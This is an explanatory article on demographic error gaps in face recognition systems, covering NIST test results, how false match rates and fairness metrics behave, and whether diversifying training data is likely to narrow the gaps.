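# Does diversifying training data close demographic error gaps in deployed vision systems?

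## What is a demographic error gap, and how does a face recognition system produce one?

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to try to identify people from photographs. Most systems make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. A demographic error gap is the difference between one system's error rates on two groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world, calls this a "demographic differential". NIST prefers that term to "bias", which already means different things in statistics, sociology and engineering, according to its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025.

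The usual proposal for closing the gap is to train the software on more diverse photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs for NIST. Their report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, lists more diverse training data among the measures that might work, along with higher thresholds and scanning the iris as well as the face. Whether more diverse data works depends a good deal on where in the system the errors arise.

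### From photograph to decision

Before a system can recognise a face, a detector has to find it in the image and straighten it, and error gaps can start at this step. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled a standard set of detection photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, and found that detection was notably worse for Black people. Leaving that group out of training also widened the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group. Failures at this stage carry into the recognition results. When an algorithm cannot extract anything from a photograph, NIST scores every comparison with it as zero, so the photograph never matches any other, even one of the same person.

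A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers that represents it, called an embedding (also a "template" or "feature vector"). The developer trains this network on photographs labelled by who is in them, adjusting it so that photos of the same person get similar numbers and photos of different people get dissimilar ones. The finished network is then used on people who were almost never in the training set. Customers don't normally retrain it on their own photographs, so the developer chooses the training data.

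Training data could plausibly produce a gap at this step. If the training set contained few East African faces, the network had little opportunity to learn which features distinguish one East African person from another, so its embeddings of different people are too close together. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current results page, describes the result as a shift in one group's scores relative to another's, and says under-representation in the training data can cause it.

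The system compares two photos by computing a similarity score from their embeddings. The score has no natural unit and is not the probability that the photos match. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) ran two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from the company Idemia returned 6803.72, and one from Paravision returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on either algorithm. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which was a failed match even though it is higher than Paravision's score.

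The system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system classifies the two photos as showing the same person. The operator chooses the threshold to suit a policy and, in nearly all systems, applies the same one to everybody, because the system usually can't adjust it to the person in the picture. A difference in scores between groups does harm only when it puts more of one group's pairs on the wrong side of the threshold.

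### The two errors and the people they harm

Testers call two photos of one person a genuine pair and two photos of different people an impostor pair. Each kind of pair can go wrong in one way:

- The **false match rate** (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold.
- The **false non-match rate** (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that score below it.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. If all of a group's scores run high, its members get more false matches and fewer false non-matches at the same threshold, and a study that counts only false non-matches will report that the system favours them.

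On a phone, a false non-match means the owner has to type in a passcode, while a false match lets a stranger in. Apple puts the chance of a false match with Face ID at one in a million, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. A group with a higher FMR has less secure phones, though few of its members would notice.

Errors at a passport gate follow a similar pattern. A false non-match delays an honest traveller, who can usually try again, and a false match admits someone carrying another person's passport. But border agencies also search new visa applications against old ones to catch people who apply again under another name. In those searches, a false match can lead to an innocent applicant's detention or deportation, and a missed match benefits the fraudster. So it isn't possible to say in general which error is worse, or even whether a higher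 error rate is bad for the person in the photograph.

Police run two kinds of face search, and bias has to be assessed differently for each. In the older kind, investigators set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. Every search then returns 50 people, whether or not the right person is in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that this makes the algorithm's gap in false positives immaterial. The human reviewer's accuracy in choosing among the candidates matters instead. In live surveillance, the system raises an alarm only when a match scores above a threshold, and a false match misidentifies a passer-by.

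*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking. Her arrest is hard to blame on the software alone, because footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot alleged shoplifters, and staff confronted customers because of false matches. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, and noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

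### Recognition is not classification

Much of the public argument about face recognition relies on evidence about gender classification. Classification software assigns one photo to a category that the developer fixed in advance, such as "woman" or "man", while recognition software compares two photos to determine whether they show the same person. Grother and colleagues complain that two widely cited MIT studies, which found poor accuracy on Black women, tested gender classifiers and no recognition algorithms, yet people cited them as proof that face recognition is biased. They accept that the studies gave fair warning that group membership can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and that software from different developers varies a lot.

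This distinction also matters for training data, because a remedy that works for gender classification may not work for face recognition. A gender classifier that fails on Black women needs to learn where the line between two known categories lies for them, and labelled examples provide that information. A recognition network has no built-in categories for the people it will be used on, so it has to learn to distinguish people who were not in its training data. Its errors also depend on both faces in the pair being compared.

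### Why small shifts in scores make large gaps

Suppose group A's impostor scores follow a normal curve, and the operator sets the threshold 4.01 standard deviations above the mean. About 3 impostor pairs in 100,000 score above it. That rate is realistic, because it is the overall FMR at which NIST sets thresholds for its false match tables.

Suppose group B's impostor scores have the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher. The threshold is then only 3.01 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.3 pairs in 1,000 pass it, which is about 43 times as many false matches. A shift of half a standard deviation produces about 7 times as many.

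The rate multiplies because the threshold is far out in the tail, where the curve falls off very steeply. If the threshold were at group A's mean, the same shift of one standard deviation would raise the rate from 50% to 84%, which is less than double. Real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly, but the example shows the rough size of the effect. The gaps in false positives that NIST measured, often tenfold to more than a hundredfold, would correspond to shifts of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 standard deviations. A network can produce gaps that large and still separate people in every group rather well.

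It also shows how a study can miss the gap. If group B's genuine scores are also one standard deviation higher, and a researcher gives each group its own threshold, the two groups have identical error rates. With one threshold for everyone, group B has 43 times the false matches. In 2019, Grother and colleagues criticised most academic studies for reporting false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which has this effect. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) finds that most papers still report accuracy per group, at group-specific thresholds. Results reported this way can't show whether new training data closed the gap in a deployed system.

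The false positive rate, the share of impostor pairs a system wrongly matches, also depends on which impostors the tester picks. Most random pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a young man and an old woman. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race gave a false positive rate a hundred times that of random pairing. NIST now pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, reasoning that a real impostor would borrow the passport of someone similar.

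### What happens in a search

Comparing one photo with one other is verification. Identification means searching one photo against a database of N people, and the corresponding error rate is the **false positive identification rate** (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone at or above the threshold. If the search consists of N separate comparisons, all N have to come out correctly as non-matches. Each does so with probability 1 − FMR, so

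FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. NIST gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million. Any one visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, that makes five false alarms daily.

The table shows the formula's results for groups A and B, assuming that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person searched for.

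| People in database | FPIR, group A | FPIR, group B | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.30% | 12% | 40 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 73% | 24 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 26% | almost 100% | 3.8 | 74 |

An FMR of 1 in 1,000 may be harmless for unlocking a door, but at that rate, searching a database of a thousand similar people will usually produce a false alarm. Operators of large databases respond by raising the threshold. To keep the FPIR at 1% with a million people enrolled, they need an FMR of about one in 100 million. The higher threshold is further out in the tail, where the same shift of one standard deviation multiplies false matches by about 200 instead of 43.

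The makeup of the database also affects the gap, because false matches occur mostly between people in the same demographic group. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which two women falsely match 100 times as often as two men, and women never match men. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a false match nearly 20% of the time, compared with about 0.8% for a man who isn't in it.

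Some search algorithms don't follow the formula, because they rescale each score using the rest of the database or use an index to search only part of it. For some algorithms the FPIR stays roughly flat as the database grows, and in 2019 Grother and colleagues found a few whose gap in false positives was too small to detect. One-to-one results are a poor guide to how such products perform, so evaluators have to test the search itself.

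The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions, so "the gap" needs to be defined as either a ratio or a difference. Going from 100 to 10,000 people, the ratio between the groups falls from 40 to under 4, while the absolute difference rises from 12 points to 74. Claims of improvement have the same ambiguity. A model that cuts both groups' false matches tenfold leaves the ratio at 43 but removes nine-tenths of the difference. One that makes group A worse and leaves group B unchanged improves both numbers without reducing errors for either group. The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, calls for both differences and ratios for each group and, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), prescribes no single fairness score.

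### What "diversifying" can mean

Diversifying training data is as loosely defined as the error gap. A developer might add a group that the training set lacks entirely, a situation Moussi and colleagues imitated by leaving groups out. If every group is already there, the developer might equalise either the number of people or the number of images per group. A set with 1,000 women at 10 photos each and 1,000 men at 50 photos each has equal numbers of women and men but five times as many pictures of men. Writers call either kind of set a "balanced training set", often without saying which they mean. The developer may also keep the number of people the same but include more kinds of lighting, camera, pose and age within a group. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) questions the groups themselves and proposes continuous demographic labels instead.

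The cleanest test of any of these is to train the same model on datasets that differ only in their demographic mix and compare the resulting gaps. Without that control, a gap could have several other causes. Cameras and lighting may produce worse photographs of some groups, for instance by underexposing dark skin. The developer may have calibrated the threshold on one population, leaving it too low for another. The network's architecture may limit how well it separates similar faces, whatever photographs it was trained on. The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, may count total errors regardless of which groups they affect. NIST attributes gaps in false positives to the combination of training data and training objective, and links gaps in false negatives to poor photographs.

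## How large are the gaps in NIST's tests, and do those tests show that training data causes them?

For their 2019 report, Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, who made up most of the industry at the time. Most of the algorithms were commercial prototypes, and a few came from universities. The developers submitted finished software, and NIST ran it on photographs that it does not share with them.

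The 18.27 million photographs showed 8.49 million people and came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The first three collections mostly comply with official portrait standards, but the border pictures don't because border staff have little time and little control over the surroundings.

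Only the mugshots included a record of race. For the other collections, NIST used country of birth as a rough proxy. Birthplace would be a poor proxy in France or the United States, where many families arrived from another continent fairly recently, so Grother and colleagues used only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, across seven regions.

### What the 2019 study found

The largest gaps were in false matches. One group's false match rate was often 10 times another's, and sometimes more than 100 times. On the immigration portraits, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, slightly lower for South Asians and Central Americans, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate, and the rates for Black and Asian people were also high. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men with most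 algorithms and on most of the photographs. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged people.

Smaller studies had already found gaps of this kind. Grother and colleagues cite one by Cavazos and others in which four algorithms produced about ten times as many false matches for Asian faces as for white ones.

Gaps in false non-matches were much smaller, usually less than threefold. The group with the most errors depended on the algorithm and on whether the photographs were mugshots or lower-quality border photos. The overall false non-match rate ranged from below 0.5% for some algorithms to above 10% for others, so a threefold gap means about one extra failure per 100 attempts with a good algorithm and perhaps 20 with a bad one.

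The mugshot results for Black people look like an upward shift in scores, with more false matches and fewer false non-matches than for white people. A team at the Florida Institute of Technology had found the same combination with four algorithms. But Grother and colleagues warn that the low false non-match rate might have nothing to do with race. Faces change with age, so a group whose mugshots were taken closer together in time would be easier to match. Asian and American Indian people had high rates of both errors, which an upward shift alone can't produce. Either the algorithms were worse at telling people within each group apart, or their photographs differed in some way that made matching harder.

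Most search algorithms had the same gaps as one-to-one algorithms. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, Black women had especially high rates of false positives, according to NIST's news release on the study. But Idemia, which has published its method, and NEC each submitted a search algorithm with no detectable gap in false positives. NEC's was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested, so a developer evidently doesn't have to accept a large gap to get an accurate algorithm.

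Grother and colleagues chose not to average the gaps across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. An airport or a police force normally uses one algorithm, whose gap may be very different from the average. Grother and colleagues also noted that nobody had formally specified how large a gap is tolerable in any use of biometrics.

The study is a limited guide to everyday use because it included no pictures from the internet or surveillance video, where the gaps may differ. Better photographs wouldn't have removed the gaps in false matches, since those appeared in high-quality portraits too.

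### Reducing fifty error rates to one number

NIST now publishes its results as online tables and adds new algorithms as developers submit them. Its table of one-to-one false matches covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. To compare algorithms, NIST condenses the 50 rates into a few summary measures, explained in its July 2022 report, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*.

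A slide from Grother's June 2026 talk gives false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, using an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics. The algorithm falsely matches two Polish men about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate is once in 3,700 for two Indian men, once in 2,600 for two Mexicans, once in 1,600 for two Vietnamese, and once in 1,550 for two Ghanaians.

The simplest measure is the worst rate over the best. Here it is 645 divided by 42, or about 15.

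The second is the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. The geometric mean of the five rates, which is the fifth root of their product, is 281, so the ratio is 2.3. NIST also reports the worst rate divided by the ordinary average, which is 1.6 in this example.

The third measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference in error rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average error rate. It is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if only one group has any errors. For these five groups it is 0.40.

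These measures can lead to different conclusions about whether an algorithm has become fairer. Suppose Innovatrics cut its error rate for Polish men to a tenth of its current value and changed nothing else. No group would be worse off, but the ratio of the worst rate to the best would rise from 15 to 155, the ratio of the worst to the geometric mean from 2.3 to 3.6, and the Gini coefficient only from 0.40 to 0.42. The first measure is so sensitive because it depends on just two groups, and errors in one of them are so rare that they are hard to count.

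According to NIST, the international standard requires both the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the company Fime and academic partners on why no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

As with the simple ratio between two groups, none of these measures reflects the overall level of error, so an operator needs the error rates themselves to estimate how many people the system will misidentify.

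### Results from 2025 and 2026

Across all 22 countries on the Innovatrics slide, the rate is lowest for two Russian men and highest for two Ghanaian men. The highest rate is 26 times the lowest and 3.1 times the geometric mean. These figures cover only young men, so they leave out the groups with the highest rates in 2019, such as elderly women.

The slide also has rates for pairs of men from different countries, and these follow ancestry more than geography. A Ghanaian and a Haitian falsely match about once in 4,600 comparisons, even though they were born on different continents. For a Ghanaian and a Pole, the rate is one in a million or lower.

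Adding women and other ages widens the range. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of the meeting at which Grother spoke, gives error rates from about 1 in 16,000 for some groups to 1 in 72 for others, a factor of more than 200.

NIST's slides from December 2025 give the latest detailed account of searches. The test database contains 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 better photographs, from application offices, of people who may or may not be in it. The eight groups combine two sexes with four regions of birth: Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia.

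With one algorithm, the false positive identification rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group of women has a rate more than three times that of European women.

The makeup of the database explains much of why the first algorithm seems to treat East Asian women far worse than West African women. The database contains 94,115 women from East Asia, 27,994 from Eastern Europe and 10,675 from West Africa. An East Asian woman therefore has 3.4 times as many chances of matching someone from her own group as an Eastern European woman, and a West African woman has 0.4 times as many.

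We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the algorithm compares faces one at a time and that nearly all false matches are within a group. Dividing 200 by 3.4 gives a gap of about 60 per comparison for East Asian women, and dividing 19 by 0.4 gives about 50 for West African women. On these assumptions, the algorithm is about equally bad at telling women apart within each group, and a database with a different makeup would have produced a different ranking. NIST warns that the table doesn't generalise to other databases.

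### Have newer algorithms narrowed the gaps?

Face recognition has become more accurate. Grother showed that false non-match rates fell between 2017 and 2026 across successive algorithms from the company Rank One, and he described the gains as broad and durable. He said that a search with a recent leading algorithm and a decent, fairly recent photograph will find the right person if that person is in the database, but he listed demographics among the caveats. Singal (2026) reported in August that the leading algorithms were converging on the mature benchmarks, in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*.

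That progress is weak evidence about the ratios between groups, because NIST fixes the overall false match rate. The Rank One chart holds that rate at one in a million for every version, so a better algorithm has fewer false non-matches at that setting. NIST's table of false matches also sets a common overall rate, so algorithms there can differ mainly in how their false matches are divided between groups.

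Accuracy can improve without changing the gap in false matches. In the previous section's example, the threshold was 4.01 standard deviations above group A's average impostor score, and group B had 43 times as many false matches. Suppose group A's genuine scores also follow a normal curve with the same spread, and average 6 standard deviations above its average impostor score. Then 2.3% of its genuine pairs fall below the threshold. If a new network raises that average to 7 and leaves the impostor scores unchanged, the share drops to 0.14%, but group B still has 43 times as many false matches.

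Developers also had little reason to work on the ratio. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that a main incentive for companies entering NIST's tests was to reduce false negatives overall. NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017, hoping they would fix the gaps, and it planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that rewarded equal false positive rates.

This seems to have had a limited effect so far. Grother (2024) listed false positives across demographics among the problems that many developers had not solved. Singal (September 2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the ranking of the leading algorithms had changed but the disparities remained. Factors of 26, 200 and more in the recent slides are also well within the range that NIST found in 2019.

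These results can't be compared cleanly over time because the algorithms and the groups differ. A clean comparison would track each group's errors across one developer's versions, but the Rank One chart doesn't separate the groups. Still, the evidence suggests that absolute errors have fallen a great deal and that large ratios between groups are still common. The choice of developer seems to matter more than the year. Some search algorithms had no detectable gap in 2019, and at least one had a 200-fold gap in 2025.

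### Algorithms developed in China

The best evidence in NIST's tests that training data matters comes from comparing algorithms developed in different countries. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that a number of algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, while most other algorithms had some of their highest rates on East Asian faces. NIST's news release describes the exception more broadly, as some algorithms developed in Asian countries.

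Phillips and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011, before deep neural networks became the standard way to recognise faces, so the pattern has persisted through at least one complete change of technology.

A chart in Grother's June slides shows one such algorithm in more detail, including its results on African faces. The algorithm, labeled mt_003, appears to come from CloudWalk, a Chinese company that has used the letters "mt" in the name of another entry. The table compares it with the Innovatrics algorithm on the same type of photograph, with thresholds that NIST set to the same nominal false match rate. The figures are converted from the logarithms on the charts.

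| Two men aged 20 to 35, both born in | False match rate, Innovatrics | False match rate, mt_003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| China | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 5,900 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,100 |

Each algorithm does best on faces from its developer's part of the world. The Innovatrics algorithm falsely matches two Chinese men about 6 times as often as two Polish men, while mt_003 falsely matches two Polish men about 13 times as often as two Chinese men.

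The Chinese algorithm's advantage doesn't extend to African faces. It falsely matches two Nigerian men about 19 times as often as two Chinese men, and two Kenyan men about 21 times as often. But it falsely matches the African men only about 1.5 times as often as Polish men, compared with about 10 times as often for the Innovatrics algorithm.

The same holds for women and for other ages. Averaged over both sexes and all five age bands by NIST's method, mt_003's false match rate for people born in China is a tenth of the rate for people born in Poland. The rate is about twice the Polish rate for people born in Kenya and Nigeria, and 2.6 times the Polish rate for people born in India.

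If these two algorithms are typical, much of the gap between Africans and Europeans in other results may come from software development that gives European faces an advantage. Most of the gap disappears when a developer concentrates on Chinese faces instead. The remaining factor of two might be there because the developer still had more European photographs than African ones, or it might have another cause.

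The algorithm mt_003 is clearly not fair overall. Its false match rate is about 500 times higher for Indian women over 65 (about 1 in 150) than for young Chinese men (1 in 76,000). Even among the young men in the table, its highest rate is 21 times its lowest, compared with 11 times for Innovatrics.

### What the comparison rules out

The reversal is good evidence against three explanations. If East Asian faces were inherently harder to tell apart than European ones, they should be harder for every algorithm, and they aren't. Poor photographs of East Asians can't explain the reversal, because NIST tested every algorithm on the same photographs. A threshold that the developer calibrated on the wrong population can't explain it either, because NIST sets the threshold itself. The cause has to be something that differs between the developers.

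Training data is the obvious candidate explanation, since a company in China can probably collect photographs of Chinese people more easily than a company in Slovakia. Grother told NIST's news office that the results were "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce more equitable outcomes. The report is worded more cautiously. It says that some other factor in how the developers worked might be responsible.

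### Why it falls short of proof

NIST didn't test whether training data causes the gaps. Grother and colleagues didn't train any algorithms or invite developers to retrain theirs on NIST's photographs. They also didn't try to model the causes of the errors statistically, partly because they would have needed measurements such as skin tone, and software that estimates skin tone may have demographic gaps of its own. Another reason was that the 189 algorithms were built separately, so each would have needed its own model.

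NIST didn't know what was in the training sets either, and used the developer's location as a proxy. This proxy is weak because companies on different continents can download the same public collections of faces, and can buy or license photographs from abroad. The finding applied only to "a number of" the Chinese developers' algorithms. Differences in their training data might explain why, but it's impossible to check without the data.

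A developer's location is at best a proxy for training data on the local majority. Black people and American Indians live in the same country as American developers, but the news release lists both among the groups with high false match rates on American algorithms, and American Indians had the highest rates. The summary of the 2019 results describes no group of algorithms that did unusually well on African faces, so there is no natural experiment for African faces like the one for East Asian faces.

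A developer's location can't explain the gap between women and men, because developers everywhere live among roughly equal numbers of both. In 2019, NIST found more false matches among women than men for every country it examined. On the mt_003 chart, women have the higher rate in all 30 combinations of country and age band, including all five for China. Among young adults, women's rate is 1.3 times men's for Chinese faces, compared with 3.3 times for Indian or Mexican faces. Familiarity with a population may therefore shrink the gap between the sexes, but it hasn't removed it.

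Training photographs aren't the only thing that varies with a developer's location. A developer usually builds many versions of a network and keeps the one that scores best on its own test set. If the people in that test set are mostly Chinese, the developer will pick a version that works well on Chinese faces, even if every version had the same training data. Chinese customers will also report failures on Chinese faces, and engineers will fix them. Companies may use different training objectives too, and Idemia's results suggest that method can matter a great deal. NIST's tests can't separate the effects of any of these from the effect of the mix of faces in the training set.

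The more serious problem is that the Chinese developers probably didn't have diverse training data. The proposed explanation is that they had a lot of Chinese faces, just as Western developers had a lot of white ones. If that's right, the comparison shows that training heavily on one group lowers that group's error rate. With mt_003, this moved the advantage from Europeans to East Asians and left a larger ratio between the best and worst groups than Innovatrics had.

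Closing the gaps would require a single network to be as accurate for every group as it now is for the favoured group. More diverse data might achieve that, or it might divide the network's capacity among more groups, making it less accurate for the favoured group and only slightly more accurate for the others. No algorithm in the developer-location comparison is known to have had a balanced training set, so the comparison can't show which outcome is more likely.

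## When should more data from a group be expected to lower its errors?

Whether more data from a group will lower its errors depends on what causes them. More of the group's faces should help if the model was trained on too few, but more training data can't recover the details that distinguish two people when a badly exposed photograph has lost them.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) made this distinction precise by splitting the gap between two groups into bias, variance and noise. They studied models that predict something about a person, such as income, rather than ones that compare faces.

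### Bias, variance and noise

If a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, the resulting models will disagree about some people. For each person, we can compare one model's prediction, the prediction most of the models make, and the best prediction anyone could make from the available information.

Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes. Two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes, and a model given only those facts can't get both right. Bias is the error that arises when the majority differs from the best prediction, usually because the model is too simple for the pattern. (Bias here is a statistical term and doesn't mean prejudice.) Variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the majority because each has learned chance patterns in its own sample.

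Chen and colleagues proved that the expected gap is

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

For yes-or-no predictions, the terms are weighted. For instance, variance has a negative weight wherever most models fail to make the best prediction, because a model that differs from the majority then makes it.

More data reduces variance, so it should lower a group's errors when they are higher because the model has seen few examples of that group. A more flexible model can reduce bias, but doesn't always. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), an analysis of a simple kind of regression, finds that some gaps between groups persist however many parameters the model has. Reducing noise requires new information about each person. If two groups differ in noise, a model without such information can close the gap only by predicting worse than it could for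 at least one of them.

Because the formula adds differences, they can cancel out. A group with more noise but less variance may have the same error as another group, and collecting more data for both would then create an error gap.

Chen and colleagues tried this analysis on three datasets, and more data looked useful to very different degrees.

The first was a set of 32,561 people from US census data, where the model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40%. But extrapolating the curves to unlimited data still left a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap in false positive rates was already about 8 points, and the extrapolation suggested that more data of the same kind would not narrow it. Men had the higher overall error rate even though the data included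 twice as many men as women, apparently because their incomes were noisier.

The second dataset was book reviews, where the model predicted the star rating from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. The errors extrapolated to unlimited data were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. When Chen and colleagues added reviews of books by women and held the number for books by men fixed, the error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men. The extrapolated figures are hard to believe because they imply that a review's text determines its rating almost perfectly, and Chen and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult to make from limited data. The experiment with added reviews is better evidence that targeted collection would work.

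In the hospital data, the model used clinical notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only about 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and more notes seemed unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding other kinds of information, such as laboratory results.

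### A learning curve with a floor

In 2021, Rolf and others proposed an equation for how a group's error depends on the makeup of the training set. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

error = a × (group's samples)^(−p) + b × (all samples)^(−q) + floor

The values of a, b, p, q and the floor can differ between groups. The term with a covers what the model can learn only from the group's own data, while the term with b covers what it can learn from anyone's. In face recognition, the latter might include how a face changes as the head turns. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which is noise plus any bias that the model can't remove.

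Rolf and others reported that their fitted values were unstable, even though every group's results in their datasets improved as its share of the data grew, which gave the curves a clear shape. Alloula and colleagues had more trouble when they fitted the equation to chest X-rays. For images taken from different angles, they estimated floors of zero with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.6, much larger than the floors of 0.30 and 0.35 they estimated for women and men. The equation is therefore more useful for reasoning about gaps than for forecasting how much data a developer needs.

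In a simplified example that leaves out the term for all samples, each group's error is 1/√n plus a floor, where n is the number of samples from that group. The floor is 1% for group A and 3% for group B.

| Samples from A | Samples from B | Error, A | Error, B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| 5,500 | 5,500 | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
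| 10,000 | unlimited | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 |

Collecting 9,000 more samples from B balances the dataset and halves the gap. More data from B can't close the gap completely, because B's error floor is higher than A's current error. To close it, the developer would also have to discard three-quarters of A's data, which would raise A's error to 3%.

Whenever the groups have equal numbers of samples, the gap is 2 points, the difference between their floors. The developer can reach this gap without collecting more data by splitting the same total of 11,000 evenly, but A's error then rises. After balancing, more data for both groups lowers both error rates and leaves the difference unchanged. The ratio between the error rates worsens from 2 at 10,000 samples each to 3 at unlimited data.

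The example also assumes that a sample is equally useful to both groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that this can fail when two groups share one model, because the same inaccuracy can raise one group's error more than the other's if their characteristics are distributed differently. If B's error were 2/√n plus its floor, B would need 40,000 samples to get the benefit that A gets from 10,000.

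### What raises the floor

In face recognition, a group's error floor could be higher because the system receives worse photographs of people in that group. Underexposure and low resolution remove information, as missing laboratory results did for the cancer patients. Training on poor photographs may help a network make better use of the information that remains, but it can't restore details the camera didn't record.

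Wrong labels have a similar effect. If one person's photographs appear under two names in a test set, a correct match between them is counted as a false match. If the training set has the same fault, the network learns to treat photographs of one person as photographs of different people, and more data with the same fault won't correct that.

Some people may also be harder for the model to tell apart. Identical twins are an extreme case, since a photograph may not contain enough information to distinguish them. For a whole population, the cause could instead be that the network doesn't use distinguishing features present in the photographs. That would be bias in the statistical sense, and a different architecture or training objective might reduce it. NIST's comparison of developers is evidence against a fixed minimum error rate for East Asian faces, since some Chinese algorithms had very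 low false match rates on them.

A developer can test whether better representation would shrink a gap by varying each group's share of the training data and measuring the gap each time. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) describes such a test on data about law students, incomes and crime, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. If a large gap doesn't shrink, something other than representation must be limiting fairness. The paper suggests that one group may be harder to learn.

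### When a group's share makes no difference

A group with plenty of room to improve can also gain nothing from a larger share of the data, because the model learns just as much from other groups' data. To test how often this happens, Alloula and colleagues continued training partly trained models on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from none to all. The tasks included finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, detecting malignant skin lesions, and identifying toxic comments.

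Going from none of a group's training data to all of it changed the group's accuracy by between 0 and about 14 percentage points. When the whole network was retrained, the average change for men and women was 0.4 points on chest X-rays and 5.8 points on skin lesions. Neither a group's previous scarcity in the data nor its poor initial accuracy reliably predicted whether it would benefit.

A better predictor was the distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, measured between examples with the same correct answer. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The network represents red and green digits almost alike, so it can train on red digits alone and still do well on green ones. But it has to represent a 3 differently from an 8, and its accuracy on low digits falls sharply if it trains only on high ones.

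They also proved a limit on the effect. Suppose the two groups' representations differ by at most ε, meaning that the probability of any event differs between the groups by no more than ε. Then changing the training mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01, balancing the data could raise a group's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points beyond any overall improvement.

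This helped predict results for two large models already trained on X-rays. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. In another experiment, forcing a model to represent groups more similarly made it less sensitive to the mix of groups in its training data. The sensitivity was already tiny, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect.

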